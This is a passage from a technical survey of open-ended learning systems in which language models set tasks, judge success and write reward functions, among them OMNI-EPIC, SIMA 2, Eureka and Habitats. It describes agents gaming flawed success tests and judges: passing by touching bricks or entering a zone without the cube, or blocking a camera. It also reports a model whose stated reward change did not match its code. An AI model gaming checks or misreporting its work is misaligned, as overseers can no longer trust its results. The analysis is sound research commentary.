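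MAP-Elites makes this weakness worse because it keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell. The longer it runs, the more of the archive consists of texts from the range where the score no longer indicates quality. A stronger judge would probably delay this over-optimisation, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models, hoping they will not all make the same errors.

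Another remedy is to use the score only as a minimal criterion, since it was informative at lower values. The researchers tried this with novelty search, accepting any sufficiently new text that scored at least 0.8. The results came close to QDAIF's on the stories that varied by both genre and ending, but were less consistent elsewhere. The comparison used the model's own scores, which don't measure whether people preferred the texts.

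### Later systems

Later work has used language models to write descriptors as well as to apply them. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) start from a short description of a task for a simulated robot arm, such as "grasp the mug". GPT-4o writes three possible scores, 16 descriptors and a program that tests for success. Each descriptor combines one of four moments, such as the gripper's first contact with the mug, with one of four measurements, such as the gripper's position. The system gives every descriptor its own grid, tries each score briefly and continues with the one that produced the most successes.

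In the mug task, this approach found an average of 403 successful grasps, compared with 6 for a single descriptor written by experts. For opening a drawer, it found 2,720, compared with 113. The experts' descriptors recorded differences that matter to a user, such as where the gripper first touches the mug, but these do little to guide a search while most attempts still miss. Garrabé and colleagues expect the experts' descriptors to cover more of these differences in longer runs, and they did not test several hand-written descriptors together. People also chose the measurements available to GPT-4o and the form of the movement, and experts wrote the test used to decide which grasps counted in the results.

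A model's judgment of novelty can also mislead. QD-Rec, the recommendation system that asks a language model whether each suggestion is new, kept adding entries to its archive throughout its runs. But Ishida and colleagues found that the archive's variety, measured by the average distance in meaning between entries, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. They think the model was accepting distinct ideas from an area the archive already covered. Judging also costs time and money. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) gives this as a reason to encourage variety while a model is writing instead of checking for it afterwards.

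Mixed-initiative tools, in which a person and a program take turns, learn from the user during the search. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros, 2022) presents one for designing ships in the video game Space Engineers. It displays a MAP-Elites grid of ships sorted by their proportions. The user picks a ship to develop further, and the program then takes several more steps on its own, choosing the cells it predicts the user would have picked. Each click therefore produces more new ships.

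When Gallotta and colleagues tested the tool themselves, a program that only copied the user's last choice stayed close to what they wanted but rarely surprised them, while random choices were mostly not what they wanted. A small neural network best balanced closeness and surprise. But when players of the game tried the tool, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the learned preferences and these simpler methods. The tool learned only which parts of the grid a user liked. Its designers had chosen the grid's axes beforehand and based the quality score on more than 200 ships that players had built.

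Some newer tools let users change which differences count as relevant as they go. In *T-DIG* (2026), an image-generation system, the user first sees the model's default images, then types the kind of variation they want or edits a suggested one, and chooses how strong it should be. They can revise these choices in the next round. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) applies a similar idea to simulations, where users can redirect the search whenever they become interested in a different region. Neither tool requires users to describe useful variety completely at the start, which suits people who only find out what they want by looking at examples.

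It is hard to test whether such tools help those people. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026), 40 participants steered a search for car wheels by repeatedly choosing one of four suggestions. The researchers gave everyone a target wheel to match so that they could measure success, and they note that this leaves open-ended creative exploration untested. A person without a target also has to decide what to try and judge the result. In OMNI-EPIC, foundation models do much of that work by proposing tasks and helping to judge whether an agent has completed them.

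## OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2: models that set tasks and judge success

A system that invents its own training tasks can spend all its time on trivial ones. An agent in a kitchen might endlessly learn to lay out the silverware in slightly different patterns. Each pattern is new and none is too hard, so a difficulty filter, such as POET's limits on the walker's score, would accept them all. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tried to restrict training to tasks that are also interesting, roughly meaning worth learning and sufficiently new.

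Researchers have tried to define interestingness with formulas, but a search that maximises a novelty formula, for example, can produce many results that differ only superficially. People can usually recognise an interesting task without a definition, and they write a great deal about what interests and bores them. Language models learn from this writing, so Zhang and colleagues used the models to judge which tasks are interesting.

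### Learning progress

OMNI still needs a way to find tasks of the right difficulty. It uses learning progress, a measure of how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently, which Kanitscheider and colleagues had used in 2021. The system tests the agent from time to time and keeps two running averages for each task. With a as a fixed number between 0 and 1, the basic calculation is:

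new recent average = (1 − a) × old recent average + a × measured success rate

new slow average = (1 − a) × old slow average + a × new recent average

learning progress = |recent average − slow average|

Suppose a is 0.2 and an agent that has always failed a task starts to succeed half the time. After one test the averages are 0.10 and 0.02, so learning progress is 0.08. After four tests they are about 0.30 and 0.13, and learning progress is 0.16. If the agent then stops improving, both averages approach 0.5 and learning progress falls back towards zero. Learning progress is also zero for tasks the agent always or never solves. Because learning progress is the absolute difference between the averages, the agent returns to tasks it is starting to forget. Zhang and colleagues also give extra weight to changes at low success rates and correct for tasks that random actions sometimes solve.

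Using learning progress avoids a problem with the learnability score p(1 − p). An agent that has to guess which way to turn in a T-shaped maze will succeed half the time however long it trains. The maze therefore has the highest possible learnability, but the agent's learning progress is close to zero. But learning progress doesn't filter out trivial variations. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood will also make progress on collecting three, and then four.

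### A language model as judge of interest

The language model receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to judge. OMNI then multiplies the selection weight of every task the model labels as boring by 0.001. If one interesting task and nine boring ones have the same learning progress, this raises the interesting task's share of the training from 10 percent to 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99 percent.

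Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting larger amounts of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms with 1,364 kinds of instruction, such as going to one object and then picking up another. A third experiment used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new ones during training. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or more than 60 percent in the kitchen.

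| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall even though it rarely practised the boring ones, presumably because the skills carried over. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language models did almost as well as an ideal judge built for comparison. They also handled other kinds of boring tasks, such as the same task under two names. But the researchers had decided beforehand which Crafter tasks were boring and produced them by simple rules. It is much easier to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood resembles collecting six than to recognise which unfamiliar skill will be useful later.

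The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The other two methods drew their tasks at random, and most of those tasks were too difficult, so part of OMNI's lead came from proposing feasible ones. Each method's result also covered only the tasks it had tried.

GPT-4 also wrote the success test for each kitchen task, as a list of states that the agent had to bring about in order. For slicing a potato with a knife, the agent had to see the potato, then see the knife, and then the potato had to be sliced. The list did not require the agent to pick up the knife.

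### Worlds, rewards and tests written as code

In AI2-THOR, people had already built the kitchen. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the training environments too, as Python programs. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". In principle this could produce any environment that a computer can simulate, but their experiments used one physics simulator and a robot modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*. The robot can move forward or backward, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The archive starts with three task descriptions written by people, and the system then repeats these steps:

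1. Pick a task from the archive at random and find the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed.
2. Show these to a language model and ask it for a new task that is both interesting and learnable.
3. Have a model write the environment, including a reward function and a separate success test. If the program doesn't run, show the model the error message and let it try again, up to five times.
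4. Ask another model whether the task is interesting compared with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. If not, discard it.
5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned.
6. Run the success test. If the agent passes, store the task as learned.
7. If the agent fails, have a model revise the environment, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and train again. If that doesn't work either, store the task as failed.

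Claude 3 Opus proposed the tasks and wrote the environments, and GPT-4o judged whether the tasks were interesting. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is harder to game than the reward function because it does not affect how the agent learns. But the test still determines which tasks and policies later agents build on.

### A bridge with moving segments

One of the first tasks that Claude 3 Opus proposed was to cross a bridge between two platforms 20 metres apart. The bridge had five coloured segments that each moved up and down every two seconds. The segments were three metres long in the description, too short to fill the 17 metres between the platforms, so the program made them 3.4 metres long, and the robot learned to cross.

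The archive also contained a bridge with gaps, which was one of the three original tasks. The model combined the two ideas and proposed a bridge with six moving segments and one-metre gaps between them. At each time step the new program gave the robot:

reward = height bonus + speed towards the centre of the end platform

The height bonus was 1 if the robot was higher than the platforms' surface and −1 otherwise. Training started from the policy for the first moving bridge, and the robot passed the success test.

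That test contains a mistake. According to the description, the robot succeeds when it reaches the end platform, which is three metres wide. The program should compare the robot's distance from the platform's centre with half the platform's width, but it uses half the thickness, so the robot passes only within 25 centimetres of the centre. The mistake did no harm here, probably because the reward drew the robot towards the same point. In the terms of Dennis's thesis, it was a false statement that caused no misspecification error.

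The system also took failures into account when proposing later tasks. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, the system proposed further crossings but none that involved pushing objects. When another agent failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles. This keeps the tasks learnable, but it also means the system may drop a task its designer wanted done.

### What the experiments found

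Faldor and colleagues first generated tasks for 200 rounds without training any agents, and assumed that every task had been learned. The tasks included football against an opponent, dodgeball and waiting on tables in a busy restaurant. Some required actions the robot can't perform. The prompt stated that the robot cannot pick up or carry objects, yet one task was to clear a construction site by picking up debris and putting it into bins.

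The program for that task counts a brick as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the brick touches the right bin, which is a solid block. A robot could therefore pass the program's test by pushing bricks against blocks. No agent attempted the task in this run, so the run could not reveal the mismatch between the description and the program.

Five shorter runs included training, which took about an hour per task on two graphics processors. In the run the paper describes in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. Over five repetitions with 25 tasks each, agents learned a median of 63 percent of the tasks when they started from an earlier policy, compared with 37 percent when every agent started from scratch.

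The prompt also affected how many tasks agents learned. In a run where the prompt included no failed tasks, agents learned only 7 tasks, and the model kept proposing tasks similar to ones they had already failed. In another run, the prompt no longer asked for learnable tasks, and agents learned none.

Fifty people checked the success tests by watching videos of the robot and reading the task descriptions. Their verdicts matched the tests' results 72.7 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been the viewers' mistakes, but the published programs do contain faults. One football program treats three quarters of the pitch as out of bounds, so a ball that rolls slightly to the wrong side ends the attempt.

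A more serious fault appears in a task where the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. The success test measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's, so a robot could pass by driving into the zone and leaving the cube behind. The reward function makes the same mistake and gives the robot five extra points for every step it spends in the zone. The program for an almost identical task measures the distance correctly, so the model could write the right check but did not do so reliably.

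Faldor and colleagues measured progress by counting the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, were eventually solved by agents, and were judged interesting by a foundation model. The model judged every solved task interesting, but this adds little evidence because a similar model had already removed tasks it judged uninteresting. A measure that did not use judgments of interest supports the method better. When the researchers sorted tasks into a grid by the meaning of their descriptions and code, the full system filled more cells than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks.

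### Judging success from pictures

Code can test for success only when it can access the relevant facts. A simulator can report a robot's position, but it has no variable for whether a pile of boxes resembles an elephant. Commercial games usually don't expose their internal state, and a camera in a real kitchen provides only images.

Researchers have therefore tried to get a reward from images. One approach, which Fan and colleagues used in Minecraft in 2022, converts the instruction and the picture into lists of numbers and rewards the agent when the lists are similar. Other researchers asked a model which of two attempts was better, or how close the agent was to finishing. In 2023 Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed using vision-language models as success detectors, which judge whether an attempt completed the task.

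Faldor and colleagues tried such a detector in OMNI-EPIC before settling on code. They gave the model one snapshot per second, the task description and the program. The detector was not accurate enough in preliminary tests, though they expected later models to do better. Their prompt may have contributed to the errors, since it told the model, when unsure, both to make an educated guess and to report a failure.

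### SIMA 2's self-improvement loop

By December 2025, Google DeepMind was using a model's judgement of video to train an agent. SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. It is a version of Gemini, Google's foundation model, trained further on recordings of people playing and on tasks with programmed success tests. After this training, the agent can improve in an unfamiliar game as follows:

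1. A Gemini model, called the task setter, looks at the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the loop starts again. The task setter can use the scores to concentrate on weak skills.

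The main tests took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The first experiment used fixed tasks, such as gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire and opening a workshop's menu, so only the scoring was automatic. The agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks at the start and on all of them by the end. Its average score also overtook that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game. This does not show that it played better than they did, because Gemini gave the scores and the rubric penalised unnecessary actions, so a person who completed a task but wandered a little would lose points.

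In the second experiment, the task setter also chose the tasks and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance. People then gave the trained agent instructions for working through the game's early stages. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 2 had before this training. This progress is better evidence of improvement than the scores, because ASKA's own rules determine whether a player has built a shelter.

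The third experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive world from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural landscapes it had not practised in. A generated world has no list of objects for a program to inspect, so these gains depend entirely on Gemini's scoring.

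The researchers adjusted the rubric to align the scores with human judgement, using a small set of attempts that people had compared in pairs. The SIMA Team does not report how often the finished reward model agreed with people. In its main evaluation of SIMA 2, however, the team used human ratings for tasks that were hard to test with a program. Five people rated each video because individual raters sometimes disagreed. Similar ratings of attempts from before and after self-improvement would show how much of the gain people could see.

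The self-improvement loop also started from a capable agent, trained on a large collection of human demonstrations that had already specified much of what competent play looks like. Without training on gameplay, Gemini models completed only 3 to 7 percent of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments.

### How reliable are the graders?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. Each model received the instruction and the recording and had to judge whether the robot had succeeded. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model correctly identifies, so guessing scores 0.5.

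The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. GPT-4o, which was current when OMNI-EPIC's researchers decided against visual judging, scored 0.69. The five models that other researchers had trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The panel did not include the largest general-purpose models of 2026, which may do better.

The models' performance depended more on the visual evidence they had to judge than on the type of robot or task. The models were reliable when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part might stop just short of its socket, none scored above 0.60. They also tended to label unclear attempts as successes, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by just over two points.

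A model judge can also be too strict. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that generates robot videos, used GPT-5 as a judge and checked it against human labels on 100 real recordings. GPT-5's verdicts matched the labels on 78 of them. It recognised 90 percent of the failures but only 66 percent of the successes.

These biases matter most for tasks that an agent is just beginning to learn. The table compares a strict and a lenient judge on 1,000 hypothetical attempts at a task. The strict judge has GPT-5's error rates, recognising 66 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures, and the lenient judge has these two rates swapped. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.78.

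| True success rate | Attempts the strict judge accepts | Attempts the lenient judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 156, of which 42 percent are real successes | 396, of which 23 percent are real successes |
| 50 percent | 380, of which 87 percent are real successes | 620, of which 73 percent are real successes |

When the agent seldom succeeds at a task, most of the attempts that either judge accepts are failures. An open-ended system keeps moving on to such tasks, so its training data can be much worse than the judge's accuracy suggests. Training might still work if the mistakes were random, because real successes would score higher on average. But if the judge keeps making the same mistake, the agent can learn to cause it, as the grasping robot did when it put its hand between the camera and the object.

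Judging tasks in games may be easier, since the screen often displays text when something happens. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which included Minecraft tasks, tested whether models could tell which of two images was closer to the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly more than 70 percent of the time on every task, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-Vision, reached 90 percent on milking a cow and shearing a sheep but was less reliable across the full set.

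Researchers also disagree about how much a judge model should evaluate. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) argues that models should decide only whether the task is done, because models trained to score progress at every step are poor at guiding an agent that starts from scratch. But a reward given only for success is sparse, so the agent needs some other way to reach its first success.

### When one family of models sets and marks the tasks

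In SIMA 2, the task setter, the agent and the reward model are all versions of Gemini. Suppose Gemini mistakes a food silo for a rain collector. The task setter might tell the agent to go to the rain collector, the agent might walk to the silo, and the reward model might give the agent the top score. Scores would rise while the agent learned the wrong name for the object, and nothing in the training loop would reveal the error.

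In OMNI-EPIC's faulty cube task, one model wrote both the reward function and the success test, and it confused the robot with the cube in both. A separate success test protects against gaming only if its mistakes differ from those in the reward. Using models from different companies might help, but models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes. The most reliable checks come from outside the models, such as human ratings or a game's own rules.

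Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it, for instance if researchers trained a task generator on the judge's verdicts. They propose updating the judge with human feedback as often as necessary, much as continued feedback prevented reward-model over-optimisation in Atari games. The risk is lower in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC because they only use the judge to filter tasks, not to train the generator. Over-optimisation is a more immediate concern for SIMA 2, which trains on the reward model's scores.

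Learning what is interesting from human writing could also narrow the search. OMNI-EPIC prompts its model for tasks that people would find useful, with real life and video games as suggested inspiration, and the model proposed football, obstacle courses and restaurant work. When Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with models, the models tended to publish near-copies of the same forms. A judge that discards whatever looks boring might discard stepping stones, such as the plain shapes among the ancestors of Picbreeder's skull.

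Faldor and colleagues reply that environments similar to those in the training data would still be useful, and that they searched online for the generated environments and found no identical ones. They also expect the models to move beyond familiar ideas as the archive fills with new discoveries, but they leave this for future research. The search suggests that the combinations are new, but football with moving obstacles is still a familiar kind of task. Their longest run, at 200 rounds, is also too short to test what happens after the familiar ideas run out.

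Familiar tasks limit someone hoping to discover something no person would have thought of, but they help a designer who wants agents to learn things people care about. That designer can steer these systems in plain English, as the SIMA Team did by asking for skills that help a player advance. The systems are less useful to a designer who needs one particular task done, because they choose their own tasks. Eureka, by contrast, starts from a task that people have already chosen and uses a language model to write the reward function.

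## Eureka and Habitats: reward functions written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed reward functions by trial and error, and 89 percent said their rewards were suboptimal. Eureka uses a language model to do this trial and error, while people still choose the task and supply a measure of success. Habitats, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, also uses language models to write reward functions, but people don't give it a task.

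### How Eureka revises a reward function

Call the supplied measure F. For a humanoid robot that has to run, F is its forward progress at each step. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, F is 1 if the drawer is open far enough and 0 otherwise. Eureka searches for the reward function whose policy scores highest on F:

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that shows which variables a reward function can use. Ask for 16 reward functions.
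2. Train a policy with each one.
3. Score every policy with F.
4. Take the reward function whose policy scored highest, and report to GPT-4 how F and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. Ask for 16 improved versions and return to step 2, for five rounds in all.

Ma and colleagues ran this five times per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions before settling on one.

A policy could train on F directly, but F is often too sparse to learn from. The generated reward functions provide more frequent feedback, for example by rewarding the arm for bringing its gripper close to the drawer handle. In the terms used for CoastRunners, F is the success test and the generated reward is the search signal for the policy. F is also used to select reward functions, so any mistake in F affects which ones are kept.

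The report in step 4 helps the model identify which term to change. In one humanoid run, the reward was exp(speed) + exp(torso height). During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had little effect, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use. The score on F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the F score, the average score on nine of the tasks was 28.6 percent lower.

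The explanations that GPT-4 gives for its changes are less reliable. For a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, it announced a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The program it wrote was:

penalty = exp(−10 × (spin speed − 5)) if the spin speed is above 5, otherwise 0

This penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so it almost vanishes when the object spins fast. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though that may have been chance, since Eureka trains only one policy per candidate. Eureka keeps a reward function because its policy does well on F, whether or not the formula makes sense.

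### Comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. The tasks' designers had already written a reward function for each. Eureka's rewards matched or beat these on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other, or 83 percent overall. The average improvement was 52 percent, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on F alone and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. The researchers capped each task's score at 3 so that a few very large gains would not dominate the average.

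The comparison favours Eureka because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same measure later used to compare it with the human designers. But it also favours the human designers, because the training algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards.

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, the original reward led to success in 11 percent of attempts, and one round of revision raised this to 91 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. Kistemaker and Whiteson make a similar point about behaviour descriptors, that a designer may know which features affect success without knowing how they affect it.

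### What the supplied measure contributes

The kettle task also shows how much a success rate depends on F. The task description asks the robot to pour water from the kettle into the bucket, but F counts an attempt as successful when the kettle's spout is close enough to the bucket, without checking whether any water has left the kettle. A robot that held the kettle level beside the bucket would pass, so the 91 percent success rate measures only how often the robot brings the spout close to the bucket.

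Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have no such measure. They tried replacing the automatic report with a person's comments, in everyday language, on how a humanoid was running. Twenty students not involved in the research then compared videos of the result with videos of Eureka's best runner according to F, which measured only speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it was slower, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

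Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call F a human-engineered "oracle" and try to do without it. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model reads descriptions of the robot and the task, proposes a measure of success and writes it as code. Three evaluators made this way vote on the best reward function in each round. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small, cheap model (GPT-4.1 nano) for both. They also tried LEARN-Opt with measures written by people. The table shows the average result over the ten runs when they retrained policies from new random starting points.

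| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human-written measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

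On average, runs of both systems did worse than the original reward on every task. The human-written measures helped a great deal with the quadcopter and the ant, and little or not at all elsewhere. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs and the best of Eureka's each beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, though some margins were small. However, Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-written measures to identify the best run. A designer without such measures would have no equally dependable way to choose among the ten reward functions. A stronger model would probably write better rewards and better measures, but somebody would still have to check that the measures described the right task.

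*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also lists Text2Reward, which revises reward code in response to human feedback, and Eurekaverse, which uses a language model to write training environments. *WATERFALL* (2026) objects that reward-writing models often receive information the agent cannot observe, such as source code, which a robot exploring an unfamiliar place would not have. It therefore restricts the reward writer to what the agent has seen or discovered.

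### A precursor without a task

All of these systems start from something a person wants done. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, had already tried growing reward functions with no task at all. Their reward function is a neural network that takes an observation and returns a number. It changes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
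2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Continue from there with random actions, and record the states these reach.
4. Retrain the reward network to give high values to the states from step 3 and low values to those from step 2, and to every state that earlier policies visited in step 2.
5. Train the next policy, reusing parts of the previous one.

The reward therefore keeps moving just beyond what the agent can already do. In a maze with a danger zone, random exploration would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner, while this method reached it after roughly 40 reward functions. Simulated robots learned to do front flips and to hop on one leg. Using the best of 50 skills, a simulated humanoid ran so well that an agent trained on the simulator's own reward for running needed about 55 million steps to match it. Meier and Mujika used that same reward to pick out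 this skill from the 50.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to lose all its lives. It often lost a life when it acted randomly, so states with the life counter at zero were soon among those just beyond its reach, and the reward shifted to them. Losing every life was new and learnable, but it made further exploration harder because the next mistake ended the game. The researchers fixed this by cutting the life counter out of the image. After learning a few hundred skills, the agent could collect a key, open a door and reach a fourth room.

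### How Habitats works

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve a whole population of reward functions, written as Python programs. Each one has its own policy. A generation goes as follows:

1. Train a new policy from scratch for every new reward function. Policies from earlier generations stay as they are.
2. Test every policy under every reward function in the population, and put the scores in a table called the cross-fitness matrix.
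3. Keep a reward function and its policy only if that policy is the best in the population on its own reward and also beats a policy that acts at random.
4. Show the results to a language model called the Planner. It decides how many new reward functions to create, picks up to three surviving parents for each, and describes in words what the new one should encourage.
5. Have a second model, the Mutator, turn each description into code. If the code fails a syntax check or a test run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

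Write M[i, j] for the average score of policy i under reward j. The survival rule in step 3 is then:

M[i, i] = the highest value in column i, and M[i, i] > the random policy's score under reward i

For example, suppose an agent can place cards in three slots on a table. The first reward gives a point for an ascending row, the second for an ascending row with equal gaps, such as 2, 4, 6, and the third for three matching cards. The average scores might be:

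| | Ascending row | Equal gaps | Three matching cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on ascending row | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy trained on equal gaps | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Policy trained on matching cards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random policy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The equal-gaps pair survives because its score of 5 is the highest in its column and beats the random policy's 0. The ascending-row pair is eliminated because the equal-gaps policy scores 8 on the ascending-row reward, while the ascending-row policy scores 6. The equal-gaps policy can score higher because training time is limited and every row with equal gaps is also ascending. The matching-cards policy is the best of the three on its own reward, but it does no better than random play, so that pair is eliminated too.

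A similar takeover happened in one of the real runs. A policy trained on a complicated arithmetic pattern beat the policies specialized in ascending rows, equal gaps, divisible pairs and consecutive numbers, and the population became less varied. The Planner then requested new patterns involving prime, even and divisible numbers, and variety recovered.

Habitats also gives the Planner two summary numbers, calculated after rescaling each column of the matrix so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Specialist quality is the average of the diagonal entries. Behavioural diversity is the average distance between the policies' rows, based on the angle between them. Habitats instructs the Planner to try bolder changes when quality is high and diversity is low, and simpler ones when the opposite is true.

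In the example, the rescaled rows are (0.75, 0.4, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two are 0.04 apart, but the third is at a distance of 1 from both, so behavioural diversity is (0.04 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.68. Most of this comes from the third policy, which learned nothing useful. Rescaling turned its single point into the maximum of 1, and Habitats calculates diversity before it removes the failures. A high diversity score can therefore come partly from policies that fail the survival rule.

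### Diversity in four environments

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats in a card game with no built-in aim and in three physics simulations: a cart with a pole attached, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They made three runs in each, with different random seeds, and compared Habitats with two simpler versions of itself. Neither has a Planner. Direct Mutation has the Mutator vary each survivor, and Independent Generation writes every reward function without showing the model any parents. The table shows the diversity of the final populations.

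| Environment | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats reached 1.8 times the diversity of Direct Mutation and 2.5 times that of Independent Generation. Final specialist quality was similar for Habitats (0.85) and Direct Mutation (0.82). Habitats stayed more diverse when the researchers ran more generations and, in the physics simulations, gave each policy at least 100 times as much training. A stronger language model, Gemini 4 Argon, raised final diversity in the card game from 0.49 to 0.80 in runs of 30 generations.

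There were only three runs, and their results varied a lot. Bolouri and colleagues also point out that each method's diversity is measured against its own reward functions, so the methods' scores are not on the same scale. Another measure counts only distinct policies that clearly beat random play on their own reward. The final Habitats populations contained on average 26 such policies in the card game (compared with 23 for Direct Mutation), 7 for the cheetah (compared with 4), 3 for the hopper (compared with 0) and 2 for the cart and pole (the same as Direct Mutation). So the higher diversity score for the cart and pole did not come with more learned behaviours.

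Habitats assigns no task, but its designers still guided the models' output through the prompts. The cheetah learned to run backwards, crawl on its belly and jump on the spot. The prompt that describes the cheetah to both models suggests "running backward" as a possible objective, along with flips, holding a posture and saving energy, although Bolouri and colleagues present the backward run as their clearest example of a behaviour that evolved without a target. The hopper's prompt suggests hopping as high as possible, which one of the featured hopper policies does. Other results went beyond the suggestions, such as a cart that travels at a steady speed with its pole hanging straight down. People also chose the variables that each prompt describes, and the instructions ask for simple rewards that lead to interesting and diverse behaviour.

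### Ten tasks that people chose

To test whether the policies were useful, Bolouri and colleagues wrote ten card tasks before evolution began, including sorting cards, collecting triplets and reaching a target sum. They took 15 random survivors from the end of each run and stopped training them. For each task, they trained a new policy that only decided which of the 15 should act at each step. They compared it with a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes on the same task. A win counted as 1 and a tie as one half, so a score of 50 percent means the two did equally well overall.

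| Training on the new task | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 episodes | 47% | 48% | 37% |
| 10,000 episodes | 62% | 53% | 47% |
| 20,000 episodes | 62% | 57% | 47% |

With 10,000 episodes, Habitats did better overall than training from scratch for twice as long. At that point, it led Direct Mutation by the equivalent of less than one task in ten. Habitats and the policies trained from scratch both scored a perfect 10 on five of the tasks, so those tasks could not show which approach was better. Habitats did better on three others and, on average, worse on the remaining two. One of the three requires two equal cards with a different card between them, a pattern that several of Habitats' evolved rewards had also required. The paper gives no scores for scratch policies stopped at 10,000 episodes, so it is unclear how much training the library saved.

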